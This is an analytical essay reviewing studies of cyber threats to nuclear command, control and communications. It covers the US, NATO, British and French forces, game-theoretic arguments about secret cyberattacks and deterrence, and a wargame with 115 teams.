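The Soviet false alarm of 1983 began with a sensor error rather than a fault in the lines that carried the sensor's data. The warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, is usually said to have reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Someone faking an attack would presumably simulate more, to avoid the same suspicion.

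### When two sensors share a weakness

Dual phenomenology should catch a mistake like the one in 1983, but a single attack on something that both sensors depend on could defeat it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simple calculation that follows uses invented figures to show how much it can matter.

Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false warning once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent. The chance that both are wrong in the same case is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has compromised a computer that handles both data streams and can make them agree. Such a compromise is 100 times more likely than two independent errors in the same case.

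| Invented case | Two independent errors | Shared compromise | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Each sensor ten times more reliable | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared compromise half as likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 19,600 |

Making both sensors ten times better reduces the total risk by only about 1%, while halving the chance of a shared compromise cuts that risk by nearly half. A third independent sensor wouldn't help much either if its data passed through the same computer.

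The result depends on the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared compromise, for which there is no evidence. If the real chance were below one in a million, coincidence would be the larger problem. Even the rate of ordinary computer errors is uncertain. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that their equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. An attacker would also choose when to strike, and might wait for a crisis, when people are more likely to believe a warning.

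The 1980 alarms were a harmless common-cause failure. NORAD's talking points from that July, now in the National Security Archive, list the "same NORAD computer configuration" as something all three events had in common, including a briefer one in late May. A route from sensor to command post that bypassed the shared equipment exposed the error. This suggests counting such routes, as well as sensors, when assessing any warning system.

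### Cut communications

In the second scenario, Russian commanders can't reach the Americans to check an unlikely warning. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also describe versions in which an attacker cuts political leaders off from the military, or operators off from the weapons. In another, an enemy trying to win the early stages of a conventional war disrupts links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They don't name a likely attacker for any of these, though in the last it would have to be a state at war with the United States. The result might be a launch based on a misunderstanding, or a loss of confidence that orders would get through.

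The study calls these scenarios plausible "as evidenced by several cases". The only nuclear case it cites is the Wyoming equipment failure. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, hackers flooded an electricity company's customer telephone lines so that people couldn't find out about a power cut. That was deliberate, but a customer service line is a much easier target than a military network built to survive a nuclear war.

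The Ohio case is weaker than it first appears. In 2003 a worm called Slammer, which overloaded networks as it spread, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station and shut down a safety display for five hours. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that operators couldn't see sensitive information about the reactor core, but the Defense Science Board quotes the official inquiry into that year's North American blackout, which describes the plant as "idled". No one needed to aim the worm at a power station, so the case does show that malicious software can reach equipment its author never had in mind, which is a real concern for any system with a forgotten connection.

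The study also mentions satellite jamming, which is perhaps better evidence. Jamming is an established military technique that can disrupt a link without breaking into any computer, and satellites carry both early warning and nuclear communications.

### Tampered components

In the third scenario, someone who has got past a company's background checks puts malicious code into parts for nuclear weapons or their delivery systems. The code can lie dormant until a crisis. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think such code is more likely to be discovered than used, and that its discovery would be more dangerous than its use. Leaders who found it during a crisis would have to decide whether it was an isolated case, what the enemy meant by it and whether more was coming. In the most extreme outcome, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider the least likely, leaders might fear they had to use their weapons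 before losing them.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer don't say who would do this. Some of their examples are general warnings without a named attacker. Speakers at a 2016 Air Force Studies Board workshop agreed that attackers could compromise the defence supply chain, and the agency responsible for American warheads had warned about its growing reliance on foreign suppliers. Other examples are reports that the United States and Russia had planned or gained hidden access to each other's civilian infrastructure. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that secure factories make many of the key parts of nuclear weapons, but they are less confident about the parts in NC3 systems.

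The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study leaves out a better precedent, which the Defense Science Board cites. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence altered 16 IBM typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service. A nuclear-armed rival had deliberately tampered with hardware at a guarded site. The purpose was espionage rather than sabotage, and an embassy typewriter doesn't go through the testing that a warhead does. But the case suggests that inspection alone can miss a skilled modification for years.

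### Theft and unauthorized control

The fourth scenario takes place in a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons. During political unrest, the security systems at a base go down and its commanders temporarily lose control of the storage site. Weeks later they find that at least one weapon is missing. The cyberattack makes a physical theft possible, and the attacker could be a state or a non-state group.

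Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey as a precedent. Turkish authorities cut power to Incirlik air base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons. They also grounded American aircraft and detained the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement in the coup attempt. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer conclude that the weapons were at "serious risk", but give no evidence that anyone tried to reach them or that hacking played any part.

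The Nuclear Threat Initiative says only that the theft scenario "should be of concern", a milder judgment than the one it makes about false warnings. That seems right. Besides disabling an alarm, the thieves would have to overcome the guards, open the storage vault and remove a heavy object from a military base. They would then have to defeat the code locks to cause a nuclear explosion. The least believable detail is that weeks pass before anyone notices, because a base that had lost control of its storage site would surely count its weapons first. The chaos at Incirlik is better evidence about where to keep nuclear weapons than about cyberattacks.

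### Official assurance and outside doubt

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's scenarios are hypothetical, and their evidence that American systems are weak comes mostly from the Defense Science Board's 2013 finding that the United States "cannot be confident" its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. A second board review, in 2017, also called for stronger protection of nuclear and other strike systems.

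The 2013 finding carries weight because the panel's 24 members spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings, many from defence and intelligence officials. They also had the results of exercises in which small teams of friendly hackers, using tools from the internet, disrupted American forces so badly that the organizers often had to restart without the intrusion.

But these exercises were about military networks in general, and no briefing title on the panel's published list mentions nuclear weapons. The panel found that "most of the systems" in the nuclear forces had never had an end-to-end assessment against the most capable attackers, and that a 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the problem for land-based missiles. It asked for such an assessment and reported no specific flaw. It also described American nuclear capabilities as "well isolated" and expected deterrence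 to remain viable, partly because few states could mount the most advanced attacks.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote neither of these more reassuring statements. They say the board concluded that the government can no longer be sure that nuclear weapons systems will always work as designed, or that it can fully secure them against unauthorized use. The first part is a fair inference from the lack of testing, but the second goes beyond the panel's recommendation on nuclear forces, which is about keeping them available after an attack. The board is also not an entirely independent source, since James Gosler, who co-chaired its 2013 panel, later joined NTI's study group.

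In the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), published seven months before NTI's study, the Trump administration stated that NC3 "remains assured and effective". In the same passage, it acknowledged "potential vulnerabilities" to cyberattack and wrote that possible enemies were putting considerable effort into cyber weapons. It also described NC3 as a Cold War legacy that had last been comprehensively updated almost three decades earlier, and promised better protection. According to the National Security Archive (2018), an earlier draft suggested that a cyberattack on NC3 could warrant nuclear retaliation, an idea that the final version expresses less plainly.

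The officials' assurance carries some weight because they can see classified tests and intelligence that outsiders can't. But the Department of Defense gave no evidence for it, and a government that doubted its deterrent would have strong reason to hide this from its enemies. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer object that such a statement can at best describe the system at one moment, and a new flaw or part could indeed change the answer the next day.

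The study's own position is also difficult to test. It holds that nobody can assume a system is uncompromised, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a system is secure, and no number of clean test results would fully meet that burden. This is a sensible rule for planning, given the possible consequences of a mistake, but it isn't evidence that anyone has broken into a system.

The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. A system can be isolated, work every day and pass its regular checks without ever having faced a attacker of the highest skill. The full assessment that the Defense Science Board asked for would help settle the matter. In December 2017 Congress ordered the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. The Pentagon published its assurance less than two months later. Outsiders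 can't weigh the annual assessments without seeing them.

The public position has changed little since. The Biden administration's posture review of October 2022 again promised stronger protection of NC3 against cyber threats but published no test results. In 2026 the Pentagon was still modernizing the system. The modernization doesn't show whether the system is vulnerable to cyberattack, because a government would replace equipment this old whether or not it had found a vulnerability.

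## Britain, France and NATO in Chatham House's later papers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2018 study covered only American systems. Europe has an extra problem because allies there connect their forces to one another and some store American nuclear bombs. Chatham House published two papers on this. *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets* (Unal, 2019) examines the satellites that the alliance depends on. *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020) examines the systems through which NATO directs its conventional and nuclear forces.

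NATO has no nuclear weapons of its own. The United States and Britain supply them, while France keeps its force outside the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. Afina and colleagues acknowledge that most public information on NATO's nuclear command dates from the Cold War. They tried to fill the gaps by talking with officials and experts under a rule against naming speakers, so readers can't tell which statements rest on those talks.

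### Five areas of protection

Afina and colleagues draw on NATO's unclassified documents to sort the problem into five overlapping areas, but the list is theirs rather than NATO policy. Pavel Karasev, a researcher at Moscow State University, notes in a review that more than half of the paper's substance concerns nuclear systems. But most of its examples come from other areas, such as drones, office networks and missile defence.

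NATO connects national networks to its own under common rules called Federated Mission Networking. Each country confirms that the systems it contributes meet the rules, and each looks after the equipment on its own soil, so every member relies on checks done by others.

A failure of software and networks would probably begin with whichever member was slowest to install updates. In January 2009 the Conficker worm infected the French navy's internal network, reportedly because of missing Microsoft updates, and disrupted logistics and messages. In an alliance, such a worm might spread to a second country. If each of the 30 members NATO had in 2020 independently had a 99% chance (an invented figure) of installing an urgent update on time, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one missed it.

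Attackers can steal data or alter it. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group operating in China and said the group had stolen the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Such details could help an intruder pose as someone with authorized access. Alteration is the more urgent danger in a crisis. NATO's ships and aircraft use radio data links to share what they detect almost in real time. The older naval link had outdated encryption and could be spoofed, and NATO introduced a better-protected one. If one ship still depended on the old link, an attacker might insert a false contact there that would reach newer ships as a report from an ally.

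The security of hardware depends partly on who made it. In 2020 several NATO members still had Soviet-era equipment, and Turkey had bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. Only the maker and the selling state fully know the design of such a system. If Turkey connected the S-400 to NATO's data links, the system might help Russia collect information about allied forces even while working properly as an air defence. Afina and colleagues found little public discussion of this risk and recommend that NATO set common security standards for buying equipment.

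Access covers who can enter a building, log in to a computer or plug something into it. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on seven contractors of the Missile Defense Agency, some of which had weak passwords or didn't always require a second proof of identity. Another audit that year found a flaw that had gone unrepaired since 1990. Afina and colleagues suggest that the contractors may handle parts of nuclear command systems, but this stretches the evidence, because the audit was about missile defence. Weak access controls are still a problem for an alliance, because an intruder could log in through the member with the laxest checks and then look like a legitimate user to all the others.

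The last area combines staff awareness with security by design, which means building in protection from the start. After the US Army gave an infantry vehicle more powerful weapons, testers found flaws that an attacker could exploit, most of which predated the upgrade. Old flaws could also expose a new, well-designed system if it has to exchange data with an ally's older one. The new system's designers can't fix equipment that another country owns, and its operators may not know how far to trust the data they receive from it.

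Unal warns that common standards leave all NATO members exposed to any weaknesses that remain in those standards. Giving every member the same modern equipment would leave an attacker fewer places to try, but it might let one flaw work everywhere. Unal doesn't say whether mixed or identical equipment is riskier, which probably depends on how quickly the alliance can repair a shared flaw once someone finds it.

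Nearly all the audits in the 2020 paper are American. Afina and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, since publishing faults shows that a government is at least looking for them. If an ally has no published faults, that may only be because none of its audits have been published.

### Borrowed satellites

NATO owns ground stations and terminals but no satellites. It once had its own satellite communications, but for political reasons it chose to rely on its members instead. These members provide services under written agreements, and each decides what to share. Britain, France and Italy have supplied communications satellites. The United States provides GPS, weather information and early-warning satellites.

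Unal lists six uses of these satellites: navigation and timing, intelligence, missile defence, communications, tracking objects in space, and weather forecasting. Navigation and timing seem to matter most, because almost every operation needs them and most of the equipment that carries commanders' messages also gets its time signal from GPS. Losing one service can therefore damage another. At worst, presidents and prime ministers might be unable to send orders, or might escalate a conflict because of false information.

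The arrangement also leaves some members dependent on satellites they cannot protect. If an attacker disabled one member's satellite, other members could lose a service and have no authority to inspect or repair the system that provides it.

Unal's examples are better evidence of dependence than of hacking. Someone disrupted satellite navigation in Norway and Finland during a NATO exercise in 2018, and officials blamed Russia, but Unal makes clear that this was electronic interference rather than a cyberattack. A weaker example is Unal's claim that machine-gun fire caused Israel's Iron Dome missile defence to launch interceptors by mistake in March 2018. In the headline of the Jerusalem Post article cited for this, the Israeli army denies that there was a malfunction.

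Unal calls any estimate of the likelihood of a cyberattack "unreliable at best", which is more cautious than the 2018 survey's claim about nuclear weapons systems. Unal instead recommends preparing for attacks whatever their probability, which is reasonable but leaves open how much a government should spend.

NATO has since acted on some of these recommendations. It declared space an operational domain in November 2019 and later opened a space centre in Germany and a centre of expertise in France. But it still relies on its members' satellites. In *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks*, Cournoyer (2025) describes a surveillance programme, launched in 2023 with 18 participating countries, that pools national satellites instead of buying new ones for the alliance. Cournoyer also warns that a large reduction in American support would severely weaken NATO's intelligence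 sharing and space operations, a problem that better computer security would not prevent.

### False confidence and false stress

Unal points out that missing data are easy to notice, but altered data may go undetected and leave a leader with a complete and plausible but false picture of events.

Afina and colleagues use "false confidence" for unjustified trust in the security of nuclear systems and "false stress" for unjustified fear about it. They are mainly concerned with public debate, where officials may play down the danger and outside experts may exaggerate it. They write that false confidence could lead to accidental nuclear use, while false stress could distort policy and waste money.

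The terms "false confidence" and "false stress" are more useful when applied to a leader in a crisis. If a screen shows a missile launch and an adviser says that someone may have tampered with the system, a leader with false confidence would believe the screen and might retaliate against an attack that wasn't happening. A leader with false stress might dismiss a real warning or mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack.

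Elsewhere in the paper, Afina and colleagues say that a state's ability to tell a glitch from a surprise attack depends on its trust in deterrence and its ability to investigate intrusions. But an investigation could easily take longer than a missile's flight. They recommend that governments release more information and that experts correct false certainties. This would improve the public debate but do little to help a leader judge whether a warning is real.

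### American bombs in Europe

In 2019 outside experts estimated that the United States kept about 150 B61 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel look after the bombs and their vaults, while the host country guards the perimeter and usually provides the aircraft and pilots, so each side depends on the other's security. A US Air Force review in 2008 found that standards varied between bases and that most of them needed more resources to meet American requirements.

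That review covered guards, fences and similar protections, but the same division could also cause problems for computer security. An attacker might disrupt a host's power supply or perimeter sensors without getting into an American system. The new version of the bomb, the B61-12, also has a digital tail kit that guides it to its target, which gives both countries more software to protect.

Turkey is the hardest case. The United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme for buying the Russian S-400 air defence system, which Washington feared could collect information about the aircraft. One concern was that the S-400 might be connected to the computer network that manages the F-35 fleet's maintenance. The F-35 was due to replace Turkey's older nuclear-capable aircraft, so the dispute, which was partly about data security, also affected Turkey's nuclear role.

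A false missile warning is probably less dangerous for hosted weapons than for missiles in silos. According to a 1987 account that Afina and colleagues cite, requesting and releasing a hosted weapon would take about 24 hours. Communications are faster now, but allies would still have to consult if time allowed, and crews would have to prepare aircraft. The larger cyber risks are likely to be a failure of base security or a loss of trust between the countries.

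Afina and colleagues identify no specific cyber flaw at any of the six bases. They ask what cybersecurity arrangements the United States has with Turkey but can't answer the question. They conclude that digital modernization and old infrastructure raise doubts about the future of hosting the bombs, but they don't call for their removal. The evidence seems sufficient to justify joint checks of the bases' networks, but not to settle whether the weapons should stay.

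### British submarines

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire, so a false warning creates little pressure to fire, though the government could shorten the notice in a crisis. Afina and colleagues also write that the Trident missile probably steers by the stars and its own motion sensors rather than by GPS. If so, a loss of satellite navigation would hurt NATO's conventional operations more than Britain's ability to retaliate.

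Britain has more than one way of sending messages to a submerged submarine, including a NATO broadcast system. Each submarine also carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters reduce what an enemy could gain by cutting communications. But they also require the commander to work out whether the government has been destroyed or the communications link is just broken, a problem Afina and colleagues don't discuss.

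Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, said in 2017 that the submarines "operate in isolation" on patrol. Afina and colleagues accept that this limits an attacker's opportunities, but argue that the submarines could also be vulnerable during construction and during maintenance ashore, the latter a point Unal and Lewis had made. Their example of a 2016 test in which a British Trident missile reportedly went off course is less convincing, because they say nobody interfered with the missile. They also wrongly describe telemetry, the apparent source of the problem, as information sent to the missile rather than from it.

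Abaimov and Ingram (2017), in *Hacking UK Trident*, a report for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), traced the paths an attacker might take during a submarine's life, from manufacture through refits and software updates to radio messages on patrol. In a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *Can Britain's Trident nuclear subs be hacked*, the report calls the claim that isolation makes Trident safe "patently false and complacent". Their approach makes it easier to see when an attacker could get in, though Chatham House's five areas are more useful for working out what a defence ministry should change. Abaimov and Ingram thought only a highly sophisticated group, probably backed by a major state, had any hope of success. Afina and colleagues cite their report on the risk during maintenance, so the two studies' agreement on that point isn't independent confirmation.

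### France

Independent studies contain very little about cyber risks to French nuclear forces. Afina and colleagues devote about three pages to France, mostly describing how the system works. The president alone can order a launch, and the chief of the defence staff verifies the order and carries it out. The order travels over a hardened network, with a separate last-resort system that uses mobile antennas. The second route is reassuring, but Afina and colleagues don't establish whether the two share equipment that a single attack could disable.

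The main French incident in Afina and colleagues' paper is the 2009 worm. Press reports said it had stopped aircraft from downloading flight plans, but the defence ministry denied this. The paper gives no indication that the worm reached a nuclear system.

They also report that France had hoped to have early-warning satellites by 2020 but abandoned that target date for technical and financial reasons. Without the satellites, an attacker had one fewer system to deceive, and France probably depended more on radar or its allies for warning of a missile attack.

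French official documents contain more evidence of the government's concern about cyberattacks than of actual weaknesses. A 2017 Senate report, which Afina and colleagues summarize, treats cyberattacks on command systems as a possible threat to both the technology and the doctrine of nuclear deterrence. The military planning law for 2019 to 2025 provides for more personnel, partly to strengthen cyberdefence and deal with vulnerabilities in command and control. France's 2019 space defence strategy, according to Cournoyer, ranks attacks on the software of space systems "among the most likely threats" and notes that the attackers are hard to identify.

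The planning law is the most informative of the three documents, because a government is unlikely to pay for work on vulnerabilities it doesn't think exist. But the law covers the armed forces as a whole, and neither Chatham House paper that discusses the documents reports a specific flaw or test result for a French nuclear system. Outsiders have no good basis for judging whether the French system is safer than the British one.

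## Academic work on secret cyberattacks and deterrence

In their studies, Chatham House and NTI mostly examine how an attacker could get into a nuclear system and what might then go wrong. Some political scientists ask what would happen in a crisis if the attacker were already inside and the target didn't know. The best-known answer comes from Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), a working paper that became a Journal of Cybersecurity article the following year. They argue that the secrecy itself could lead to war, because both sides would think they were in a strong position and neither would back down.

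### Strength that must stay hidden

Gartzke and Lindsay start from the premise that a state that wants to deter an attack must convince its rival that it can do terrible damage in return, so it has good reason to reveal its weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to this because knowing about them hardly helps a rival stop them. An army that learns of a planned tank attack can prepare for it, but a state that knows about its rival's nuclear missiles can still lose its capital if a single one gets through. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, yet it paraded its missiles through Red Square and let foreign satellites observe its bases.

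According to bargaining theory, two rivals who agreed about how a war would end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting, because war is costly. They may fail to settle if each expects to do well in a war. Visible nuclear arsenals remove much of this disagreement, because both sides can see that a war would be a disaster.

Cyberattacks, by contrast, can fail once the target learns of them. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Gartzke and Lindsay, but patches followed within weeks of its discovery. Such weapons are therefore hard to use as threats, because a vague threat sounds like a bluff and a detailed one reveals what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem". Other military secrets present a similar problem. Japan, for example, could not have threatened the United States with the attack on Pearl Harbor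 without ruining the surprise.

Suppose one state secretly disables another's NC3. The balance of power has changed, but only the attacker knows, so it sees no need to back down. The target still trusts its weapons and may take risks it would not take if it knew. The target's allies may be too bold for the same reason.

Gartzke and Lindsay think cyberwar usually helps strong states a little and rarely does great harm. They consider attacks on NC3 an exception, though one that adds only slightly to a very small risk.

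### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and do not come from Gartzke and Lindsay. Two nuclear-armed states dispute a territory worth 100 points to each. If they fight, the target keeps the whole territory when its retaliation works, and the attacker takes it when the retaliation fails. Each side loses 20 points by fighting, whatever the outcome.

At first, both believe the target's retaliation would work with probability 0.95. The target values a war at 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 points, and the attacker values it at 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15. Both would therefore prefer a compromise that gave the target 80 points and the attacker 20.

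The attacker then plants malware in the target's NC3 and lowers its own estimate to 0.30. War is now worth 0.70 × 100 − 20 = 50 points to the attacker, so it rejects the 20 points it would have accepted before. The target, which knows nothing of the malware, still insists on at least 75. Their minimum demands add up to 125 points, but there are only 100 to share.

| What the two sides believe | Least the target will accept | Least the attacker will accept | Is a compromise possible? |
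|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 0.95 | 75 | 0 | Yes |
| Target believes 0.95, attacker 0.30 | 75 | 50 | No |
| Both believe 0.30 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Target believes 0.95, attacker only half trusts its malware | 75 | 17.5 | Yes |

A compromise would be possible again if both sides knew about the malware and it still worked. But the attacker can't create that situation by revealing the malware, because the target would remove it and both estimates would return to 0.95.

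Compromise is impossible when the difference between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the territory, exceeds the combined cost of fighting. Here the product is 0.65 × 100 = 65 points, and the combined cost is 40.

The example assumes that the two sides can divide the territory, that they care only about the average result, and that the target suspects nothing. A real government might wonder why its rival had suddenly become so confident, although a bluffing rival would behave the same way.

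The most important assumption is that the attacker trusts its own malware. If it thought the malware had only a 50% chance of still working, its estimate would be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625. War would then be worth 17.5 points, and the attacker would again accept 20. An attacker would naturally have such doubts about malware it could not openly test on the real system. If it trusted malware that had stopped working, it would reject the compromise and fight a war that it believed was worth 50 points but was actually worth −15.

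### How good would the malware have to be?

The example favors the theory in one respect, because 20 points is a very small loss for a nuclear war. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper 2017), a report from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how much this matters. Soper starts with the game of chicken, in which two states each choose whether to stand firm or submit, and the worst outcome for both is that neither submits. He then adds a chance that a cyberattack will stop the other side's missiles.

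A state with this ability will stand firm whatever its rival does, provided that the chance of success is above a threshold:

threshold = D ÷ (D + G)

Here D is how much worse a nuclear exchange would be than backing down, and G is how much better a win would be than a compromise. If D is ten times as large as G, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The attacker in the worked example has a 70% chance of stopping retaliation, which would be enough only if D were less than about 2.3 times G. Soper expects the threshold to be close to 100% in a real nuclear standoff.

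In Soper's basic game, cyber weapons never make a full nuclear exchange more likely. If neither side's cyber ability exceeds the threshold, the probability stays the same. If only one side's does, the other backs down. If both sides' abilities do, both stand firm, but so many launches fail that a full exchange becomes less likely.

This result doesn't refute Gartzke and Lindsay, because both sides in the basic game know how good the cyber weapons are. Soper also analyses a version in which they don't know, but does not calculate the probability of a nuclear exchange for it. The basic calculation leaves out one-sided nuclear attacks.

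Soper's threshold suggests that the secrecy argument is strongest against small arsenals. A state might be able to stop more than 90% of the possible retaliation with malware if it faced a handful of missiles, but it could hardly expect to do so against a large, varied arsenal. Gartzke and Lindsay reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They think the most dangerous pairs consist of a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is better able to break in and the weak one is less likely to notice.

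### If the target finds out

Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what might happen if the target detects an intrusion, or wrongly believes it has.

| What the target knows | NC3 really is compromised | NC3 is not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| It detects nothing | Higher risk of war | Deterrence holds |
| It detects an intrusion but can't fix it | It gives way, or rushes to launch | It gives way to a bluff, or rushes to launch |
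| It detects an intrusion and fixes it | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Many earlier writers worried most that a target would discover an attack and fire its weapons before losing the ability to do so. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but point out that a government that learns it is weaker than it thought also has a reason to compromise. They therefore consider an undetected attack more dangerous. Their argument is convincing if the government is calm and has time to think, but less so if it discovers the intrusion when missiles may already be on their way.

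In the 2019 paper, Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judges only four plausible. Lindsay considers the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous, and it is the only one that could cause a war between leaders who made no errors of reasoning. Most of the others require panic, misunderstanding or some other mistake.

NC3 is attractive to an attacker because disrupting it could weaken a whole arsenal without destroying each weapon. Access is also useful for spying in peacetime. Lindsay nevertheless thinks defenders may have the advantage in such complex and closely guarded systems. Even after an attacker's long preparation, the target might change its systems once fighting started, and that risk would be a reason to strike early. A sensible attacker would want other weapons ready in case the malware failed.

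The difficulty of an attack makes it less likely but also makes overconfidence more dangerous. Lindsay lists overconfidence as a separate route to war. The political scientist Ben Buchanan describes another, which he calls the cybersecurity dilemma. An intruder might enter a rival's NC3 only to gather information, perhaps even to check that the rival's deterrent works. The rival couldn't easily tell this from preparation for an attack, because both use much the same methods.

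Some historical evidence suggests that states want this kind of advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that an East German intelligence officer learned about from secret documents. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders. The details remain sketchy. The programme relied on electronic warfare and physical attack rather than malware, but the reported plans still made sense only if the Soviet Union didn't know about them in advance.

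### Futter and Lin on definition and complexity

Andrew Futter's *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) is broader. It gathers public information on how the main nuclear powers are modernizing their command systems and trying to keep out states and terrorists, according to *Hacking Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a review on an engineering ethics blog. Futter argues that "cyber threat" covers several different dangers, including the theft of nuclear secrets, attacks meant to cause a launch and attacks meant to prevent one.

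These distinctions help show that the secrecy argument applies only to attacks that prevent a launch. Stealing a warhead design doesn't change what either side could do in a crisis soon afterward, and a terrorist trying to cause a launch has no interest in a compromise.

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, is more concerned with errors and misunderstandings. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), he distinguishes two kinds of risk to the United States. An enemy might stop it from using nuclear weapons when it had decided to, or might carry out a cyber operation for some other purpose that American leaders then mistake for an attack on their nuclear forces.

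Lin connects both risks to modernization. Each new function adds complexity, which generally makes a system harder to secure. In slides for a talk at the National Academies (2021), Lin notes that the old NC3 system has never failed catastrophically and that its operators have had time to correct its faults, neither of which can be said of a new system.

This is a good reason to be careful about adding functions, but a weaker reason to keep the old equipment, which may never have faced a highly skilled attacker. Gartzke and Lindsay also quote the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2015 that the risk of failure was rising as parts of the system aged.

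Lin also questions launch on warning. According to the summary in American University's *Book Review*, Lin argues that false data from a computer fault or an attack is more likely than a deliberate nuclear war, so giving up the option would prevent more danger than it created. The comparison isn't quite complete, because it also needs to consider how much giving up the option would change each risk. Most false data would not lead to a launch, and the option might itself be one reason deliberate war is unlikely.

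Lin worries that leaders will see signs of an attack and misread them, so more time and better contact with the other side would help. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about leaders who notice nothing wrong and are therefore overconfident, which more time to think might not correct.

### A wargame with 115 teams

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a game to study how people might behave in a crisis if one side could disable the other's NC3. The 580 players included military officers, officials, technology workers and students, and played in 115 teams. The researchers ran the game online, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and at universities, a military college and a nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States.

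Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took control of a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan for each scenario. The players then answered a survey. The researchers looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons or put them on alert, tried to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, or handed launch decisions to junior commanders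 or machines.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that did so had a cyber weapon.

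The percentages come from small numbers of teams. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so the difference between 41% and 28% on alert is about four teams. The result for nuclear use is stronger. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had a cyber weapon. If having one made no difference, the chance of that would be well under 1%.

Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among those whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% said in the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, as did 48% in the second. But some teams responded by handing over launch decisions. One told junior commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under such an order, a commander who mistook a computer fault for a cyberattack might start a nuclear war.

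### What the game supports

The game supports the part of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory that concerns the attacker. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to attack its NC3 through cyberspace. Nineteen of those 39 combined the cyberattack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable.

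The players had been told that the weapon had a high probability of success, so those who trusted it did so partly because of their instructions. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence, because slightly more than 30% of them still included such a weapon in their plans in the second scenario.

The game doesn't test the other part of the theory, about a target that doesn't know it is vulnerable, because every vulnerable team knew it was. There was also no live opponent, so the game couldn't test whether two sides would reach a compromise. The vulnerable teams' caution fits Gartzke and Lindsay's view that discovering a weakness can encourage restraint. It counts against the idea that a vulnerable state will rush to launch, although reading about a weakness in a handout is much less frightening than discovering one during a real invasion.

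Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon in the game stronger than a real one was likely to be. They had expected that even this weapon might make little difference, which would have been an informative result. Because it did make a difference, the game is weaker evidence about the less powerful and less reliable weapons that states probably have. Only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The two states in the game were also equally strong, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about unequal ones.

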